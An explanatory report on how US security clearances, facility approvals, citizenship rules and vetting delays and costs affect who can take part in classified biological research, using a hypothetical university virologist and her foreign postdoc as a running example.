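# Security clearances, secure facilities and foreign scientists in classified biological research

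## What has to be in place before classified biological work can start?

Classified biological research is life science whose data, methods or findings the United States government keeps secret to protect national security. Most American biology is not classified. Classified work falls under the same secrecy system that protects weapons designs and spies, which checks people, organizations, rooms and computers separately. A scientist can begin only when all four of these conditions are met. The government must have found the scientist eligible to see secrets at the right level (a personnel clearance). The scientist's task must require the particular information (need to know). The government must have approved the employer for secret work (a facility clearance). The work must take place in rooms and on computers that the government has accredited.

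These requirements are often hard to meet in biology, because many life scientists in the United States are not citizens, and many universities and biotechnology companies have neither the approval nor the secure space for classified work. A classified program to test how much AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon would face the same limits.

Suppose a defense agency asks a university virologist to join a Secret-level study of how well the country could detect a deliberately released virus. She is a US citizen, but her closest collaborator, a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, is not.

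### What the government classifies

The present rules on what may be secret come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Only an official with written authority can classify new information, and only if the government owns it, controls it or had a hand in its production. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the expected damage sets the level:

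- Confidential, for damage to national security
- Secret, for serious damage
- Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage.

An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and must choose the lower classification level when there is significant doubt about which level applies.

The order also limits secrecy to certain subjects. Biology enters mainly through intelligence activities and sources, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and scientific matters that bear on national security. In practice, this means threat intelligence (what a foreign laboratory or a terrorist group is doing), studies of where detection or medical defenses would fail, and some military applications. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, so the virologist's ordinary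 work stays open. But they may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that none reveals alone. For example, a review of published papers written for the government could be classified if it lists gaps in the country's defenses.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, drew the line in a similar place in its *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025). The report proposed a national research network with two levels. At the unclassified level, members would share data, knowledge and tools, and the committee expected universities and companies to take part mainly there. At the classified level, cleared members would develop applications for defense and intelligence agencies. The network is only a proposal, so it indicates where specialists would draw the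 line but not how much biology is secret now.

Some information has controls beyond those for its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that concerns or derives from particular sources, methods or analytical processes. It is not a level above Top Secret, but the Director of National Intelligence sets up separate access systems for it, and a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs specific approval to see it.

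A special access program restricts a particular body of secrets to a small group. Unless a statute requires the program, a senior official must first find that the information faces an exceptional threat or is exceptionally vulnerable, and that the normal eligibility rules would not protect it well enough. Ordinarily, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, or their principal deputies, can create one. The Secretary of Health and Human Services is not among them, so the main federal health department would need special authority from the President to set up such a program for its own biological research.

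The Energy Department has its own clearances, L and Q, because it guards Restricted Data, which is information on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and on the production and use of nuclear material. An L clearance requires the same tier of background investigation as a Secret clearance, and a Q clearance the same tier as Top Secret. The levels of access don't match exactly, because an L holder may see ordinary Secret information but Restricted Data only up to Confidential. A Q holder may see both kinds up to Top Secret. The virologist would probably deal with these clearances only if the study ran at one of the department's national laboratories.

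### The cleared person

*Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), which President Clinton signed, sets the standard that an applicant for a clearance must meet. Investigators first examine the applicant's background, and a trained official then decides whether the applicant is eligible, a step known as adjudication. A clean record is not always enough, because the applicant's history must positively show loyalty, honesty, sound judgment and freedom from conflicting allegiances, among other qualities, and the official must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The applicant must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and give written consent for the government to access their financial, credit and foreign travel records.

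Only US citizens are eligible for an ordinary security clearance, so permanent residents do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country. A naturalized virologist is eligible, although the adjudicator may still weigh her ties abroad.

The exception is the limited access authorization. Under the 1995 order, an agency with compelling reasons may grant one to a non-citizen with special expertise for a specific program, project, contract or grant. The person may see information only up to the level that the United States would release to their country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of their life. Only the agency head or a designated senior official can make exceptions to these terms, and only to further substantial national security interests.

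Employees of companies and universities face a stricter version. It appears in the industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, published as the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Employers must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified information. The government may grant an authorization in rare cases, where a specific contract urgently needs the person's unique or unusual skills and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency has to approve the request. Even then the authorization stops at Secret, and it does not cover:

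- Restricted Data, or the related category of Formerly Restricted Data, which concerns the military use of atomic weapons
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as encryption keys
- information that a US disclosure official has not found releasable to the person's own country, or whose foreign disclosure the government has wholly or partly prohibited
- classified information from a third country's government, or anything that such a government gave the United States in confidence
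- NATO information, unless the person is a citizen of a member state, that state has certified the person's clearance, and the access is for a specific NATO contract.

The bar on access to intelligence is probably the most damaging of these restrictions for biology. It excludes reports on foreign weapons programs, which provide much of the reason for a study like the virologist's. That leaves mostly vulnerability work and defense applications at Secret or below, and only where the United States would share them with the scientist's government. A British postdoc might qualify if no American had the same skill, but a Chinese postdoc would be very unlikely to, even with a skill no American had. Neither could start before his investigation was complete, because the rule allows temporary eligibility only for citizens.

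The industrial rule does not limit an agency's power to grant access directly to people it chooses. The broader wording of the 1995 order applies to an agency's own staff and consultants, so a foreign scientist may be somewhat more likely to get access by working directly for an agency than through a university contract.

In an emergency, an agency head may also disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible, when an imminent threat to life or the defense of the homeland requires it. The agency head must keep both the amount of information and the number of recipients to a minimum. A fast-moving outbreak might qualify, but a planned research program probably would not.

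### The need to know

A clearance alone does not entitle the virologist to see any particular piece of classified information. Whoever holds it must decide whether she needs it for her task, confirm that she is eligible, and challenge any request that seems unjustified. She might see the performance figures for a detector but not the intelligence report that led the agency to worry about that virus.

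Agencies may not request or approve more security clearances than they have a demonstrated, foreseeable need for, and contractors may not use requests to build up what the Code of Federal Regulations calls "a cache of cleared employees." This is difficult in biology because the specialist an agency needs next depends on which pathogen turns up. An agency can clear someone for a single project, but the project must already exist, and the agency must set a date or event that ends the access.

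### The cleared employer and the accredited space

The virologist cannot apply for a clearance on her own. Under the industrial rule, a contractor submits the request, and only for its own employees and consultants. It cannot give her access above the level of its own facility clearance, which is a finding about an organization, not a building. Interviewees told MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, that the term confuses newcomers, and its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) recommended replacing it with "entity clearance."

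If her university has no facility clearance and does not want one, she has two other routes. She can become a consultant to a cleared company, which then counts as her employer for security purposes. She may see classified material only on the company's premises or during authorized classified visits elsewhere. The agency can also engage her as its own consultant and process her clearance under its own procedures, outside the industrial rule. Either route allows her to take part as an individual but does not bring her laboratory, equipment or students into the study.

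A university with a facility clearance also needs approved storage before it can keep classified material, and an approved area for work that will not fit in a safe. Compartmented intelligence requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF).

The rule defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. This is a problem in a shared laboratory, because a student who can read a screen over the virologist's shoulder has access even if he doesn't look. Computers that store or process classified data must also keep out unauthorized people, so she could not analyze the study's secret results on her department's ordinary cluster.

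### Approvals that are not clearances

The virologist may already have a federal approval that sounds like a clearance. The government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* requires anyone with access to one to have approval from the health or agriculture authorities, which follows a security risk assessment and lasts at most three years.

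The assessment is a records check. The FBI's *BRAG SRA Overview* describes analysts who take a form and fingerprints, search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases, and report whether the applicant is a "restricted person." According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, that category takes in:

- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
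- fugitives and unlawful drug users
- people unlawfully in the country
- people with certain mental health adjudications or commitments
- people with a dishonorable discharge from the armed services
- members and agents of terrorist organizations
- nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism, unless they are US permanent residents, and anyone acting for such a country's government.

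The authorities may also refuse a person whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of being a foreign agent or of involvement in terrorism.

A foreign scientist who is lawfully in the United States can therefore pass the pathogen check, and for most nationalities citizenship is no obstacle. The check excludes people only on specific grounds, whereas a clearance requires a positive finding of trustworthiness. Access to a select agent means possessing it or being able to gain possession, while access to classified information means knowing it. The virologist's postdoc could lawfully grow a listed virus and still be barred from reading a Secret paragraph about it, and a cleared analyst who could read the paragraph would have no right to handle the vial. If the secret study used a live select agent, the virologist would need both approvals.

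Outsiders also mistake controlled unclassified information for secrets. It is information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. An agency could share it with the virologist before she had a clearance, subject to its handling rules. The category excludes data that her university produced for itself and keeps on its own systems, provided the data never came from the government or from work on the government's behalf.

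Export controls can also apply to unclassified work. They cover conversations inside the United States, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The arms trade regulations also cover technical help to foreign persons in designing, producing or using listed military items, even when the help is given on an American campus. If the detection study produced a controlled but unclassified method, the university might need a license before the virologist could teach it to her postdoc.

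## How many life scientists in the United States could hold a clearance?

In 2023, 58.5% of biology postdocs at US universities held temporary visas, so at most 41.5% could have held an ordinary clearance. The citizenship requirement excludes a smaller share of established scientists, because many who came from abroad later became citizens. Probably between three-quarters and four-fifths of life scientists with doctorates working in the United States are citizens, though some of them would still have trouble getting a clearance because of family or work abroad.

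### How the surveys count citizens

Most of the figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency that surveys scientists and engineers. The categories in its tables usually do not match those in the clearance rules.

Many tables give the share of workers who are foreign-born, but this group includes naturalized citizens, who are eligible for clearances. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) covers everyone who works in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), including nurses and carpenters as well as researchers. In 2023, 7.8 million of these workers were foreign-born. About 52% of them had become US citizens by naturalization, and another 5% were citizens from birth because they had American parents.

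Other tables separate people on temporary visas from everyone else, which groups permanent residents with citizens. Permanent residents are not eligible for clearances, so the combined group is larger than the number of people who could hold one. This is easy to miss in *Postdoctoral Appointees* (2025), a fact sheet from the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), because its chart of science postdocs labels the combined group "U.S. Citizen."

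The share of life scientists who are foreign-born and the share on temporary visas set limits on how many could be eligible for a clearance. Scientists who are not foreign-born are almost always citizens, so their share is the minimum. Nobody on a temporary visa is eligible, so the maximum is the share who are not on one.

| Group | Survey | Finding | Could meet the citizenship rule |
|---|---|---|---|
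| University biology postdocs, 2023 | Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering | 58.5% on temporary visas | At most 41.5% |
| Biology postdocs at federally funded research centers, 2023 | Survey of Postdocs at Federally Funded Research and Development Centers | 46.4% on temporary visas | At most 53.6% |
| Graduate students in all sciences, 2023 | Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering | About one-third on temporary visas | At most about two-thirds |
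| Life scientists with doctorates, 2023 | National Survey of College Graduates | 46.2% foreign-born | At least 53.8% |
| Bioengineers, biomedical engineers and medical scientists, 2022–24 | Current Population Survey | Almost half foreign-born | At least about half |

### Postdocs and graduate students

Universities had 19,520 postdocs in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2023, according to NCSES's *Biological and biomedical sciences postdoctoral appointee and doctorate-holding nonfaculty researcher demographics*. Of these, 11,422 held temporary visas and 8,098 were citizens or permanent residents. NCSES does not count permanent residents separately, so the number of postdocs eligible for a clearance was below 8,098 by an unknown amount.

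The share of biology postdocs on temporary visas has been growing, and was about 54% in 2021, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The total number of biology postdocs then rose to 20,234 in 2024, according to NCSES's *Distribution of postdoctoral appointees across science, engineering, and health fields*. Across science, engineering and health, NCSES counted 40,746 postdocs on temporary visas that year, 6.8% more than in 2023.

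The federal government was the main source of support for 53.9% of biology postdocs in 2023. Research grants were the most common form of support, and they generally allow a laboratory to hire foreign postdocs. A classified contract would allow this only in rare cases, so an agency that classified a project could lose researchers it was already paying.

Biology departments also employed 8,589 people with doctorates who were neither postdocs nor faculty. Many of them probably have the steady laboratory experience that a classified program would want, but NCSES does not collect data on their citizenship.

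Federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run for the government, are closer to classified work. They include most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. NCSES's *Field of research of postdocs at federally funded research and development centers* lists 237 biology postdocs across all the centers in 2023, of whom 110 (46.4%) held temporary visas. So did 46 of the 89 postdocs in biological and biomedical engineering. At most 127 of the biology postdocs could therefore have met the citizenship rule, a small pool for a program that might need specialists in one family of viruses. These figures exclude the centers' permanent scientists, who may be more likely to be citizens.

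Figures for graduate students are less precise. About one-third of graduate students in science hold temporary visas, according to FASEB (2025). The share in biology is probably lower, because foreign students are more common in computing. NCSES's *STEM Talent* reports that temporary visa holders earned 61% of doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, but 23% of those in health sciences. Biology had about 101,000 master's and doctoral students in 2021, so even if only one-fifth held temporary visas, about 20,000 could not work on a classified project with their supervisors.

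### Established scientists

In 2021, 46.6% of life scientists with doctorates were foreign-born, according to NCSES's *The STEM Labor Force*. The 2023 figure was 46.2%. The drop is probably not a real trend, because NCSES changed both the age range and the definition of "foreign-born" between the two reports.

The foreign-born share of life scientists depends heavily on education. In 2023 it was only 16.6% among those whose highest degree was a bachelor's and 24.1% among those with a master's. A classified laboratory would therefore find it much easier to recruit eligible technicians than eligible researchers with doctorates.

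NCSES's overview does not report how many foreign-born life scientists with doctorates had become citizens. Among all foreign-born workers in science and engineering occupations, NCSES found that 55% had naturalized, 21% were permanent residents and 24% held temporary visas. If foreign-born life scientists with doctorates followed the same pattern, a rough estimate is that about 79% of all life scientists with doctorates, including those born in the United States, would be citizens.

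Other fields give a slightly lower estimate. Among engineers with doctorates, 58% were foreign-born but 73% were citizens. For computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates, the figures were 57% and 71%, so roughly half of the foreign-born in each group had become citizens. If the same were true in the life sciences, the citizen share would be about 76% to 79%.

The published shares group faculty and postdocs with scientists in companies and government. Because so many postdocs hold temporary visas, they probably lower the overall share of citizens, and the share among professors and senior company scientists may be higher than the estimate.

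### Companies and government

The closest figures for biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms are by occupation, not by company. In *The Contributions of Foreign-Born Workers to U.S. Health Care*, the economist Zavodny (2025) found that about 82,000 US bioengineers, biomedical engineers and medical scientists, almost half the total, were foreign-born. Most of these 82,000 worked in research and development services, hospitals, drug manufacturing or universities. She wrote the study for the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that has published several papers on the benefits of immigration, but her data come from a large government survey.

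Zavodny's figure does not separate citizens from noncitizens. The National Science Board does so by industry, although it has no separate category for biotechnology. Combining its figures gives the share of each industry's STEM workers who were noncitizens in 2023:

- 12% in professional, scientific and technical services, which include research companies
- 9% in manufacturing, which includes drug makers
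- 9% in educational services
- 4% in health care and social assistance
- 2% in public administration.

These shares cover all STEM workers, so they probably understate the barrier in a biotech company's research department, where more people have doctorates. An agency that staffed a classified study with its own scientists would lose very few of them to the citizenship rule, but if it brought in a company's research team, it could lose several key members of that team.

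### Are the scientists a program needs most already citizens?

A program that assesses biological threats needs experienced people, and experienced people are more often citizens. If so, the postdoc figures exaggerate the problem.

The evidence suggests that for many foreign biologists the citizenship rule is a long delay, often lasting through the postdoc and the first years of a permanent job. Temporary residents made up only 10% of doctorate-level workers in science and engineering occupations in 2023, far below their share of biology postdocs. Many foreign scientists also stay long enough to become citizens. Of those who earned US doctorates on temporary visas between 2017 and 2019, about 73% were still in the country in 2023, and the rate for the life sciences was between 75% and 80%. Getting permanent residence can take years, and a permanent resident must normally wait another five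 before applying for citizenship.

AAU, an association of leading research universities, cites a 2022 report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that more than half of the STEM doctorate holders in defense-related industries were foreign-born. The finding does not show how many held clearances, since companies in these industries also do unclassified work.

The argument works best for tasks that a senior scientist can do alone, such as judging whether an intelligence report describes a plausible weapon. It is weaker for laboratory work, because professors usually direct experiments that postdocs and students carry out. Someone who has just spent three years growing a virus may know more about its practical difficulties than the head of the laboratory. The virologist could read the secret study and advise on it, but she would need a different team to run its experiments.

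Zavodny's data suggest that foreign-born scientists are especially important for this kind of work. Among biomedical researchers in 2019 and 2021, 72% of the foreign-born said their main activity was research and development, compared with 60% of those born in the United States. They were also more than twice as likely to have a PhD (57% against 26%). These differences suggest that a simple headcount understates the loss from a citizenship rule, but they do not measure how much work would stop, because some of the foreign-born researchers are naturalized citizens.

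### How foreign ties affect citizens

A citizen can still be refused a clearance because of connections abroad. Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in the Director of National Intelligence's Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in 2017. Several cover situations common in academic biology.

Suppose the virologist was born in China, became a US citizen and calls her parents in Shanghai every week. Under the guideline on foreign influence, the adjudicator asks whether the contact creates a heightened risk that someone could manipulate, pressure or coerce her. The answer depends partly on the country, including its human rights record and whether it spies on the United States. It also depends on the relatives, since parents who work for the Chinese government would raise more concern than parents who run a shop. Property or savings in China could count against her too.

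She can answer these concerns by showing that her ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that she would resolve any conflict in its favor. A career, a home and children in the country would help. She could also argue that a foreign contact is too casual and infrequent to create a risk, but this is hard to show when the contact is a parent. The appeal board of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews contested cases for contractors' employees, has held that applicants with close family in a hostile country have a very heavy burden of persuasion.

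Dual nationality does not disqualify anyone by itself. The guideline on foreign preference concerns conduct, such as hiding a second nationality or using a foreign passport instead of an American one to enter or leave the United States. A virologist with British and American passports would probably have little difficulty if she disclosed both and used the American one at the border.

Work abroad can raise questions about foreign contacts, money and loyalty. A completed fellowship in Germany would probably matter little. A continuing paid post at a Chinese university would be much harder to defend, because a separate guideline covers outside employment that could conflict with security duties. Concealing the post on the application would itself be a ground for denial.

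At least 39% of biology postdocs at U.S. universities in 2023 had earned their doctorates abroad. Those who later become U.S. citizens will have years of foreign study and contacts for clearance investigators to check.

Many naturalized scientists also come from countries that US security officials treat as adversaries. For 2023, the National Science Board counted about 250,000 naturalized STEM workers born in China, 64,000 born in Iran and 54,000 born in Russia. All of them met the citizenship rule, but those with close relatives in their country of birth could expect close scrutiny. The counts cover all STEM occupations, so they do not show how many were biologists.

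No public figures seem to show how often adjudicators deny biologists clearances because of foreign ties. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes its decisions with the names removed, so outsiders can see how judges reason about a relative in Shanghai or a foreign bank account. But these decisions cover only contested cases, which leaves out applicants approved without a hearing and scientists who never applied because they expected a refusal. The share of life scientists who are citizens is therefore an upper limit on the share who could get a clearance, and nobody outside the government can say how much lower the true share is.

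### How often the exception is used

There appears to be no public count of limited access authorizations, the exception for non-citizens, so it is impossible to say whether any foreign biologist has one now. The total number of authorizations is probably small because the conditions are strict.

Nationality would rule out more scientists, since the information must be releasable to their own governments. In fall 2025, 29% of international doctoral students in science and engineering in the United States were from China and 15% were from India. The rule would exclude almost all the Chinese students from work on biological defenses. Indian students would have a better chance, depending on what the United States was willing to share with India on that subject.

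### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration tightened the rules for foreign students and workers several times in 2025 and 2026. Four changes are particularly relevant to biologists:

- From late May to mid-June 2025, US consulates stopped scheduling new interviews for student and exchange visas while the State Department prepared wider checks of applicants' social media. Many foreign postdocs come on exchange visas.
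- In June 2025, a presidential proclamation barred or restricted entry for nationals of 19 countries, including Iran. A later proclamation extended the restrictions to more than 35 countries from January 2026.
- In September 2025, another proclamation imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for one year. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers, and the payment applied to universities as well as companies.
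- From February 2026, the lottery for H-1B visas favored higher-paid jobs. This mainly affects biotech and drug companies that hire junior scientists, because universities are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas.

International enrollment in science and engineering fell by 9% between fall 2024 and fall 2025, according to early figures from NCSES. Master's enrollment dropped by 24%, mostly among students from India. Doctoral enrollment rose slightly, from about 129,000 to 132,000, and the number of doctoral students from China barely changed. NCSES did not explain the fall or report biology separately.

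Doctoral enrollment would respond slowly to new visa rules because a doctorate usually takes five years or more. Most of the students counted in fall 2025 had arrived before the changes. A drop in new arrivals would take several years to affect the number of foreign postdocs. The postdoc figures for 2023 and 2024 predate all four changes.

Even a large fall in the number of foreign postdocs would not by itself give a classified program more people to choose from. If half of the 11,422 postdocs on temporary visas had left in 2023, the share who were citizens or permanent residents would have risen from 41.5% to about 59%, but there would still have been 8,098 of them. That number would grow only if laboratories filled the vacancies with Americans. Fewer foreign scientists would also stay and become citizens, so the supply of eligible senior scientists could shrink in the 2030s.

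Since April 2025, Congress has also barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, unless the Energy Department grants a waiver. Two of these laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, also do research on biological defense. The share of biology postdocs at federally funded centers who hold visas may therefore have fallen since 2023.

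Some scientists are also finding it harder to become citizens. In December 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services paused pending applications, including those for naturalization, from nationals of the 19 countries in the June proclamation. The hold covered Iran, and about 24,000 Iranian-born STEM workers in the United States were not yet citizens in 2023. An Iranian virologist who had completed her five years as a permanent resident could not become eligible for a clearance until the government lifted the hold or exempted her. The hold did not cover China or India, the two largest sources of foreign doctoral students.

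## How long does a clearance take, and what does it cost?

A US citizen employed by a contractor waits about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance and six and a half months for a Secret one. The government pays at most a few thousand dollars for a typical investigation. The salary of a scientist who cannot start work while waiting can be more than 20 times that.

### The three stages

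The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. In September 2026 ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published the agency's latest average times for contractors' employees:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
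| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

During initiation, the virologist fills in a long questionnaire about her life, and her employer submits it. Investigators can return the case if fingerprints are missing or the form is incomplete. Across the government, they rejected 2.9% of submissions between April and June 2026, and fixing each one took an average of 12.5 days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming the vetting system. A scientist who has studied and worked in several countries has more to list, and so more chances to make a mistake.

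Investigators then check criminal, credit and other records, and may interview the virologist and people who know her. After that, an adjudicator weighs the results against the 13 guidelines.

Adjudication is now the longest stage at both levels, partly because the agency finished many old investigations and sent those cases to the adjudicators. By February 2026 about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases from contractors were waiting for a decision, roughly twice as many as five months earlier. These figures come from the March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), the committee where government and contractors discuss industrial security. A DCSA official told the meeting that her colleagues were quickly closing new cases that raised no concerns, and that she expected much faster decisions by the next quarter. The September figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones, but they show little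 sign of faster decisions.

The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told the same meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That rate covers all occupations, not only scientists.

### Why the published figures disagree

Official figures from 2026 for how long a Top Secret clearance takes range from 57 to 243 days, mostly because they measure different things.

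| What the figure covers | Period | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, full process, all cases | Reported September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Contractors, full process, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government, full process, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole government, full process, fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
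| DCSA investigations only, all cases | April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| DCSA investigations only, fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 49 days | 67 days |

The government-wide figures cover "moderate-risk" and "high-risk" positions, some of which don't require a clearance, so they match the Secret and Top Secret levels only roughly.

Until 2026, agencies usually left out the slowest tenth of cases, following an approach that Congress set in 2004. The Performance Accountability Council now reports all of them. The change lets a reader work out how long the slowest cases took. If the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days:

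(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217

The same sum for moderate-risk investigations gives about 129 days. Naturalized scientists with family abroad, or citizens with years of foreign study, are probably more likely than most applicants to fall into this group. No published figures cover these scientists separately, but even the all-case average may be too low for them.

In the last three months of 2025, contractors waited 22 days longer than the government-wide average for Top Secret clearances and 64 days longer for Secret. One reason, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026), is that the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits. At the Secret level, investigations take almost the same time for contractors (59 days) as they do overall (57 days), so most of the extra delay seems to come at adjudication.

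Some figures cover only the investigation, not the months that a contractor's employee then spends waiting for a decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for January to March 2026 reported the fastest investigations in over a decade. By the end of the quarter, they took 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. The council later gave average investigation times for the whole quarter of 51 days for Secret and 90 for Top Secret.

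The council also revises its numbers. In *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a recruiter's blog, Jones noticed that the government-wide figure for Secret clearances in late 2025 dropped from 104 days in one report to 92 in the next, with no explanation.

### How reliable are the data?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked seven agencies' clearance data for fiscal year 2024. It found that more than 60% of the data were inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, December 2025). Of the figures on processing time, 86% were wrong, a third of them by 20% or more.

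Most of these errors came from a calculation method that did not follow guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the clearance system. The method affected the reported times for 95% of the clearances the government completed. As a result, much of the data that Congress and the public saw for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

Agency officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward, so the 2026 figures should be better in this respect. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. The government-wide average for high-risk cases rose from 183 days in the summer of 2024 to 199 that autumn, when fiscal year 2025 began, and the correction may explain part of that rise.

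GAO made four recommendations, including one to set up a regular process for checking the agencies' data. The intelligence director's office neither accepted nor rejected them, and objected that it lacked the expertise to conduct audits. GAO still lists all four as open. The Performance Accountability Council has since said that the office will address them.

### The backlog fell, then demand rose

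DCSA had about 259,000 investigations pending in the summer of 2024. By the first quarter of 2026 that had fallen to about 101,000, close to the agency's target, and investigations had become much faster.

The queue then began to grow again. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 121,000 pending cases for April to June 2026. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* puts the total for the same quarter at over 152,000, up from a low of 98,000 in January. The council does not explain the difference. The larger number may include follow-up investigations of people who already hold clearances, which tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter.

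Demand for initial investigations has also been high since February, including from contractors, and the council reported a surge of requests from the military and other agencies. One civilian agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances as it tried to rebuild its staff after cuts in 2025 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A biology program that put forward its first candidates now would join a growing queue, and the council has warned that investigations could slow in the coming quarters.

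DCSA hopes automation will speed up background checks. In June 2026 one of its officials described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that staff then review (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The headline's "months to hours" can apply only to some checks or cases, because the average contractor investigation still takes two to three months.

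Success is better documented for simple adjudications. In 2025, software approved more than 102,000 simple cases across 34 agencies, saving an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case. An applicant with relatives in Shanghai would probably not count as a simple case.

### Polygraphs, nuclear clearances and the records system

Intelligence agencies usually take longer than the Defense Department. *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, a page on their joint careers site, gives an average wait of 9 to 12 months. Some agencies require a polygraph test, and some require a psychological or medical examination. ClearanceJobs lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons many candidates wait longer than the averages, but there seems to be no public figure for how many days the test adds. That delay would matter most for biologists who need to read intelligence on foreign weapons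 programs.

The Energy Department may be somewhat faster. Charts from the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting cover the fastest 90% of initial cases at the department's contractors, which run most of its national laboratories. In every month of 2025, these cases averaged less than 200 days at the Top Secret tier, which is used for Q clearances, and about 110 days or less at the Secret tier. The contractors received 2,741 decisions at the Top Secret tier in the last quarter of 2025 but only 410 at the Secret tier, so a laboratory biologist who needs a clearance is more likely to face the longer process.

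A late and expensive computer system has also held back reform. In 2015, two security breaches exposed personal information, including vetting files, on more than 22 million people. The Defense Department began building a replacement system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It paused development in 2024 after missing several targets, and now plans to finish in fiscal year 2027.

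In *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony to Congress for GAO, Czyz (2026) put spending on NBIS and the older systems at $2.4 billion through fiscal year 2024, with another $2.2 billion to come by 2031. Her team found the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. Average times for initial Top Secret clearances grew longer between 2022 and 2025, but she did not say how much of this was due to NBIS. NBIS probably affects waiting times mainly indirectly, because several planned improvements, such as better data for moving clearances between agencies, depend on it.

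### What the government pays

The agency that requests an investigation pays for it. DCSA (2025) set the prices that took effect in October 2026:

| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, including adjudication | $735 | $6,240 |
| Other agencies, investigation only | $455 | $5,890 |
| Monitoring afterwards, per year | $83 to $95 | $83 to $95 |

Foreign ties can make an investigation more expensive. Inquiries abroad cost $990, and an extra interview in a Secret case costs $1,056. The Defense Department also pays $74 for a further screening whenever an applicant reports a foreign connection on the form. If the virologist's family in China led to all three, her Secret investigation would cost $2,855, almost four times the basic price.

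These prices are unchanged from the previous year. They rose 10% in fiscal year 2026, after six years of staying level or falling, according to *For Administrators*, a guidance page from the National Institutes of Health. The fees would still be a small part of a research budget. Top Secret vetting for 20 scientists would cost an agency about $125,000.

### What the wait costs

An employer does not pay for the investigation, but it may have to pay someone who cannot yet do the job. Suppose a biotech company hires a scientist at $200,000 a year for a Top Secret contract and has no other work for her. The average wait of 243 days would cost the company about $133,000, or 21 times the Defense Department's fee. For a Secret contract, the cost would be about $108,000.

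Few scientists would be completely idle while waiting for clearance. A university virologist would carry on with her open research and might lose almost nothing, although the classified study would still start late. A small company that had hired someone for a single contract could lose more. Even if its new scientist could spend three-quarters of her time on useful unclassified work, it would lose about $33,000. The council acknowledges that many qualified people have chosen not to work for the government because of the vetting process.

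The government offers a priority service for Top Secret cases, but not for Secret ones. It costs the Defense Department an extra $499. The scientist's salary is $548 a day, so the service would be worth buying if it saved a single day. But the agency would pay the fee, while much of the saving would go to her employer.

### Interim clearances

An interim clearance shortens the wait by giving a citizen temporary access to classified information after the first checks come back clean, before vetting is complete. There appear to be no public figures on how many contractors' employees receive one, or how quickly.

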